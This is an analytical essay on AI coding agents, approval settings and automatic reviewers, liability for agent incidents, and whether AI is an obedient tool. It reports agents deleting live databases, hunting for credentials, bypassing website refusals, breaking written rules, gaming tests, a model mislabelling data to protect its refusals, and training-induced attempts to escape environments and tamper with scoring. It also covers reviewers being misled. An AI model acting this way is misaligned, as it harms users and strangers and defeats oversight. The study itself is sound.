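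Defaults shifted quickly toward automatic review in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and has since become the built-in starting mode in the terminal on every plan. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" option on 22 May and made automatic review the recommended default a week later. Its cloud agents, which run on their own machines, never ask for approval. Running an agent on a separate machine protects the user's files but not necessarily other people, as the case of MJ Rathbun showed.

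### What people do with them

In February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how its users' habits changed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the agent starting until it stops.)

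Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and more than nine in ten turns still ran without interruption. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%), so a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that experienced users are catching oversteps.

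Users who do see approval requests nearly always accept them. Anthropic first reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and in August its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%, both based on the company's own records. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, so they can refuse when they have something substantial to read.

Many users had also chosen to receive fewer approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's own staff, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with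 no approvals.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users both hear about more incidents and have more requests to answer. The survey cannot show whether this is the reason, and its respondents were not a representative sample.

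### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who approve many requests to stop paying attention to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and some of these users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script does.

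Most requests are harmless and a careful person would accept them, so a high acceptance rate does not prove fatigue. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, yet it denied 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour in a separate test. Measuring whether people are paying attention requires showing them requests already known to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the software replaced the text of one approval request in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and automatic review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures imply that at least 27 commands were both rejected by testers and blocked by automatic review.

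| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer with a live database. This explains less well why their rejection rate for dangerous commands fell during the sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat.

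Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under automatic review. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and their choice may depend on the work they are doing. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

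Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer let through about nine (17%) of 52 real overeager actions by Claude. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, though the August experiment suggests that few people check that carefully for long.

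Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not guarantee security, and report that testers misled it into approving commands. It also does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial products, objects that users may have little or no control over such reviewers. Cursor partly addresses this by accepting plain-English instructions, such as one requiring approval for every command to a particular cloud service, but these only make the reviewer more likely to block a command. Anthropic's version is firmer because it includes rules that its reviewer should never waive.

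No autonomy setting fully determines whether an action belongs to the task. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, an agent can respect every permission boundary and still exceed what the user asked for. An agent allowed to edit a folder can tidy the wrong files without triggering a permission request. Having the agent consult the user helps, and Zhang and colleagues found fewer oversteps in runs where it did, but every question adds to the user's fatigue.

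### Four parties to one deletion

The PocketOS deletion is a useful test of responsibility because one company trained the model, another made the harness, and a third wrote project rules and ran the agent. Crane has not published the approval setting, so part of the user's share of responsibility is uncertain. It is easier to establish what each party could have foreseen.

Anthropic, which trained the model, could foresee this kind of failure in some detail. In one incident from its own log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other keys instead of asking permission. The agent at PocketOS did almost the same thing. Anthropic writes that it had documented such overeager behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. A month before the deletion, it had also introduced a reviewer designed to block searches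 for stray keys, but in Claude Code, not in Cursor. It could not have known that a key in PocketOS's files would open the live database.

Cursor knew that agents sometimes ran commands against users' instructions, because customers had complained. Its current settings protect against automatic file deletion, but a command sent to a hosting company doesn't delete files on the user's machine. Automatic review, which might have flagged the command, reached Cursor's users five weeks after the deletion. Cursor was also better placed than its customers to know how often approval requests went unread.

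PocketOS relied on the rules it had written. Lemkin's loss had been widely reported nine months earlier, so the company could have known that a model may break a written rule. PocketOS was also the only party that could have known the key was in its files, though Crane did not know how much access the key gave.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the user who chose the approval setting. Anyone can foresee that turning approval off makes an unreviewed command likely. But blaming the user for the deletion assumes they would have caught the command if asked. It was a single web request, the kind of text tired users approve, and if PocketOS's developers were like Anthropic's testers, most would have approved it.

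On this evidence, the suppliers could better foresee what kind of accident might happen, because they see many users' sessions, while the operator could better foresee where it would do harm. It seems fair to hold suppliers responsible for defaults, warnings and the model's known tendencies, and operators for the access they give an agent. Railway was neither a supplier nor an operator, but it had perhaps the clearest warning, because another customer had lost a volume through the same channel eleven days earlier.

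Users also may not have chosen the setting they are on. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that approving one command had changed the approval setting for all their work, because a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" was already ticked. The reply accepted that this "isn't clear enough on consent". Most people on a new default never chose it. And if repeated approvals reflect habit and pressure to finish, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, a long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusted the agent.

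Users often accept the blame. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost years of course data when Claude Code deleted a live website after a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that would have prevented the loss. Amazon similarly called a December outage a "user error". The outage reportedly followed changes by Amazon's own coding tool, Kiro, and the users were its own engineers, so the label moved the blame from the company's product to its staff.

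### When the person harmed is a stranger

The argument that the user switched approval off is about how a user and a supplier should share a loss. Grigorev lost his own data, and Fowler spent his own money. Each had accepted some risk in exchange for convenience, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the loss he should bear.

The argument fails when the agent harms someone other than its operator. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", which is close to switching approval off. Shambaugh hadn't agreed to this, so the instruction doesn't make him share the blame. It makes the operator more responsible, because the operator gave up the chance to read the attack before it appeared. The personality file adds to the operator's responsibility, since it may have encouraged the attack. In practice, this doesn't help Shambaugh much, because he doesn't know who the operator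 is.

The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had chosen it as a supplier, but there is no sign that they had any say over its coding agent. A dispute between PocketOS and Cursor about approval settings would have been irrelevant to them on the Saturday when customers arrived and the bookings were missing.

In the Philadelphia and Australian cases, there was no outside user to blame, because Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models and also set up and ran the agents. Any argument a supplier might make about a customer's choice of setting would apply to its own staff. The companies could also hardly claim not to know about the general risk. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users want.

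The settings mostly protect the user. The two lists in the Claude in Chrome guide bar or restrict purchases, deletions and the entry of sensitive information, which could harm the user's finances, data or privacy. Neither list includes sending a message or submitting an ordinary form, although the guide advises users to supervise closely when an agent sends messages in their name. A false police tip with the name left blank would not clearly have broken any of these rules. A setting designed to protect strangers would require approval before an agent first contacted anyone outside the user's organisation.

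### What the law provides

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of legal principles many US courts consult, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Because software cannot consent in this sense, the institute's 2006 restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. That puts the first responsibility on the user or operator, but it doesn't settle what responsibility the developer has.

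A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in February 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this as "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave wrong information. The case also involved a company's own customer, so it does not directly help someone who is not a customer. Its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that takes actions, since a company has more control over what its software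 may do than over every sentence it writes.

California has made part of this reasoning law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If one of the rental firms sued in California, PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic could not defend themselves by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

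The statute removes only that defence. A claimant must still prove the case, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause it, or that somebody else was more at fault. Each of the four parties to the PocketOS deletion would therefore blame the others, and foreseeability would become central. A developer's published incident log could count against it. The law doesn't require the victim to have been a customer, so Shambaugh could in principle rely on it too, if a California court had jurisdiction and he could find the operator.

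According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, proposed in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it would not override stronger state laws. The word "unintended" would matter in court because a developer might argue that the operator intended the action, which is the question in dispute over Rathbun's attack.

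Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though a fine would not compensate anyone harmed. On 4 December, Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, but that the plans were not final. Both companies had disclosed the intrusions by their agents.

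The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to the companies for the incidents in which they had the most control.

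## What open-ended delegation did to the idea of AI as an obedient tool

According to the obedient-tool claim, a computer does only what people have told it to do, so an agent that does damage must have been obeying someone. Applied to AI agents, this could mean that they follow their users' instructions, that programmers wrote their behaviour, or that they have no aims except those people gave them. An agent could meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so each needs its own test. Whether the agent was obeying anyone is also a separate question from who must pay for the damage, which lawyers are still arguing about.

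### Instructions, programming and aims

The clearest test of whether agents follow instructions is Lim and Neo's experiment with Kimi K3, which broke a written rule against editing read-only files in 13 of 100 sessions, at least once after acknowledging the rule. Lemkin's agent also broke a rule, but he never published the full prompt. Kimi K3 was mostly obedient, but its violations contradict the claim that a computer does only what people tell it to do.

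Programmers wrote only part of what the agent did to Yue's inbox. OpenClaw's developers found the code that ignored her stop messages and changed it almost at once. But the model composed the command to trash everything older than 15 February during the session, so no such code exists for it. A model's tendencies come from training, in which developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise the score. Developers can strongly influence the result, but they don't write the individual actions.

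Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment tests whether agents have aims of their own. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave wrong labels when correct ones would have helped developers train away a model's refusals, although nobody in the task had asked it to protect the refusals. But Anthropic trains its models to hold values, and the aim may have come from that training. If only users and operators count as giving a model its aims, the experiment refutes the claim that agents have no aims of their own. If training counts too, the claim can hardly fail, because everything a model does comes from its training in some way.

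Outside the laboratory, this last version of the claim holds up best. In the cases of Fowler's eggs, Lemkin's records and Crane's volume, the harm seems to have been a side effect of an assigned job. MJ Rathbun's attack may be an exception, depending on how much of it came from the personality file.

### From a command to a goal

Suppose a user types a command to download a specific table from a web address. The program either fetches the table or returns an error, and anyone can compare the command with the record of what the program did. If the website refuses the request, the program stops because the command includes no instructions for what to do next.

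Suppose the user types "find out how much the government spent on this medicine last year", an invented request that resembles the task OpenAI's agent was doing in June 2026. The agent might take these steps and return the right figure.

| Step | Did the user ask for it? | Does the request reasonably imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for spending figures | No | Yes |
| Open a statistics agency's website | No | Yes |
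| Request the figure there, and receive a refusal | No | Yes |
| Try another government website | No | Yes |
| Get around that website's refusals | No | No |
| Read files that the website does not publish | No | No |

The agent did what it was told in producing the result, but nobody told it to take any of the six steps. Four of those steps were harmless, so "nobody told it to do that" is a poor complaint against an agent. OpenAI used both weaker and stronger wording for the Australian intrusions. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the models had accessed websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That wording also describes the harmless steps. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published a week earlier, used "not authorised to",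 which describes only the last two.

What a user says and what they permit are usually the same for a single command but differ for a goal, and then only the question of what they permitted is useful. Lovelace's sentence about the Analytical Engine holds up better here than the slogan people made of it, that computers do only what they are told, because her sentence applies only to what people "know how to order".

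The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes an Australian case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The user got what they had asked for, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, meaning a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

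Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between the task that users authorise, the single operations that the software checks, and the outcome, where the harm appears. A user could approve 47 operations in a row without learning where they lead. Huang uses a test from a Google DeepMind framework for delegation, under which an instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. By that standard, most open-ended use of agents involves granting a licence.

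The test suits vague assignments, such as the one Rathbun's operator gave. It does not help with the research task, where the outcome is easy to specify (a figure and its source) and the harm came from the steps the agent took. It also does not help with the failing software test in the online shop, because "the test passes" is a formally specified outcome that an agent can achieve by altering the test. Users would have to specify the acceptable steps as well as the outcome, but they usually delegate because they don't know the steps.

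People who test agents have a similar problem, because a score for the final answer doesn't reflect the steps the agent took to reach it. A researcher quoted by Scimex, a science news service, argued in July 2026 that tests must cover an agent's full sequence of actions, because the danger in that month's intrusion had built up step by step.

### A prediction from 2016

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a way to avoid the problem by building advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. It could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. On this view, an agent differs from a tool in that it carries out the best action instead of only reporting it.

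Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools of this kind would lose to agents because people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to the destination than given directions. The person who approves each step also becomes more of a bottleneck as models get faster. If a job takes five minutes of computing and five minutes of waiting for approvals, a model ten times as fast cuts the total only from 10 minutes to 5.5. Dropping the approvals as well would cut it to half a minute.

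Events have mostly borne this out. Companies that sold chatbots in 2023 were selling agents by 2025, and many users of those agents approved commands in advance or turned approvals off. Branwen also expected that people would check an AI's suggestions less as they came to trust it, so even a pure tool would not be safe. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which fits that expectation, although they had little time to build up trust.

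Developers arrived at agents by a different route from the one Branwen described in 2016. The essay's second argument was that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. Developers instead first trained models to predict text, which made them close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, and then wrote a harness that carried out the commands in the text. Shlegeris needed only a thin layer of software to do this. In a later revision of the essay, Branwen admits that the danger of a tool behaving like an agent had seemed "mostly theoretical" until GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, proved good at imitating agents.

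Karnofsky was right that working out an action can be separated from carrying it out. Manual approval and Replit's Plan Mode both put a person back between the two steps, but they are settings that are easy to switch off.

### The defence

The most careful defence of the word "tool" is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The word "should" makes part of their position a recommendation, which no incident can refute. Their argument also does not depend on the model being obedient, because they would keep control through external safeguards such as access limited to what the task requires, reversible actions, monitoring, and automatic cut-offs.

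The PocketOS deletion supports them, because the model's mistake would have done little harm with the delay that Railway has since added. They were also right to expect that a person who must review every action would start approving actions without checking them, or lose out to a competitor with a less safe method.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts about how companies would respond look weaker. They predict "immediate shutdown and redesign" for a robot that breaks traffic laws or steals when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. Companies did redesign their systems, as when Replit separated its databases and OpenAI tightened Operator's confirmations, but they rarely shut anything down, and Lemkin and Crane kept using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a system to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusted it with important ones. Yue did that for weeks with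 her test inbox.

They saw that handing over whole tasks would be an "ever-present temptation" and thought the resulting risks would naturally limit it. In 2026, the year of most of the incidents, Anthropic and Cursor moved their defaults away from human approval. A model now did the checking, but this was not simply a loss of control, since Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did.

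The best evidence that AI is still an obedient tool comes from Anthropic's July 2026 statement on the three security-test incidents. Anthropic said it had seen no model "pursuing a goal of its own" in those runs, and that the models had done what the evaluation asked. It later withdrew its claims about what the models had believed, but the claim about goals has held up better. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and both are ways of pushing an assigned task too far. However, the July statement covers only a few runs, and in all of them the models were told to break into something.

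Douglas Wood, a retired technology lawyer, states the defence much more bluntly in *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?*, writing that the agent that broke into Hugging Face was "perfectly obedient, but to a flawed objective". Wood objects to the phrase "went rogue" because it turns decisions about access, monitoring and containment into a story about a machine's personality. The objection is sound, and asking who supplied the objective and the access is a good way to start an investigation. "Perfectly obedient" is less useful, because any damage can be described as obedience to a badly worded objective, so nothing an agent did could ever count as disobedience.

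*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a more academic version of this argument. Engineers call software autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers since Kant have used the word for a being that can give itself moral law. The paper argues that explaining an accident by a system's autonomy confuses the two meanings and hides the role of the people who trained the system, set its permissions and deployed it. Amazon's coding tool Kiro, for example, deleted and rebuilt a live environment to fix a defect. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but had written the rule for human engineers and never extended it to agents.

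That omission is a human decision, or a failure to make one, and it deserves the attention. But Amazon's label of "user error" concealed it just as well as blaming a rogue machine would have. Medsker and Virmani also struggle to follow their own advice, since they write that Replit's agent "lied" to Lemkin.

People can be responsible for an agent that did not obey them, just as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite that nobody ordered. A reader can therefore accept everything Wood, Medsker and Virmani say about accountability and still reject the claim that agents do only what people tell them to do.

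### The attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, disputes the claim that AIs are just tools, on the grounds that they are "grown, not crafted". Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by supplying the answers a test expected and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. Anthropic's engineers did not want it to cheat, but training had rewarded cheating whenever the scoring failed to catch it.

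Anthropic's later disclosures, summarised in Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* (2026), are stronger evidence because they come from the company that did the training. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to an imagined reviewer and had responded to a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. When Anthropic rechecked its training tasks that spring, it found problems in more than 10% of them, including scoring that a model could exploit.

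Anthropic then trained a research model on 80 tasks with known loopholes. In simulations afterwards, the model tried to escape its test environment and tamper with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models misbehaved to that degree. Anthropic treats the link to its real incidents as a hypothesis, but the experiment shows how a habit of exploiting loopholes can grow into behaviour that nobody requested.

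Explicit prohibitions make an action much less likely, but Kimi K3 and Mythos 5 both sometimes broke them. Programmers would not accept that level of reliability from an ordinary command.

Developers also failed to predict particular actions, even when they knew the general risk. Anthropic's tests gave it little warning about the version of Mythos 5 it released, and OpenAI learned about the Medicare intrusion only from old records. Programmers can miss bugs in conventional software too, but they can read the code to find the cause. Investigators of the 2026 incidents, whichever explanation for the oversteps they favoured, instead had to rerun the models many times and compare the results.

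The attack on the idea of AI as a tool goes too far when it treats unpredictability as a sign of will. The supplement compares a model that leaves its test environment to a screwdriver that plans its way out of the toolbox, but the agents in most of these cases were trying to finish a job someone had given them. Developers can also influence a model that is "grown". In one test, Mythos 5 often tried to cross the boundary of its environment, while its retrained successor, Mythos 5.1, never did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, relies mainly on the changes that superintelligent AI may bring, and these incidents cannot settle whether those changes will happen.

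Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies have the great advantage of not requiring anyone to predict what a model will do. A database that rejects deletions will reject even one that nobody foresaw. But someone must have built the barrier first, and an agent on the live web encounters thousands of systems that its operator does not control. Lemkin's supplier could add a second database after the first accident, whereas Services Australia, whose website had a flaw, had to withstand an agent it did not know existed.
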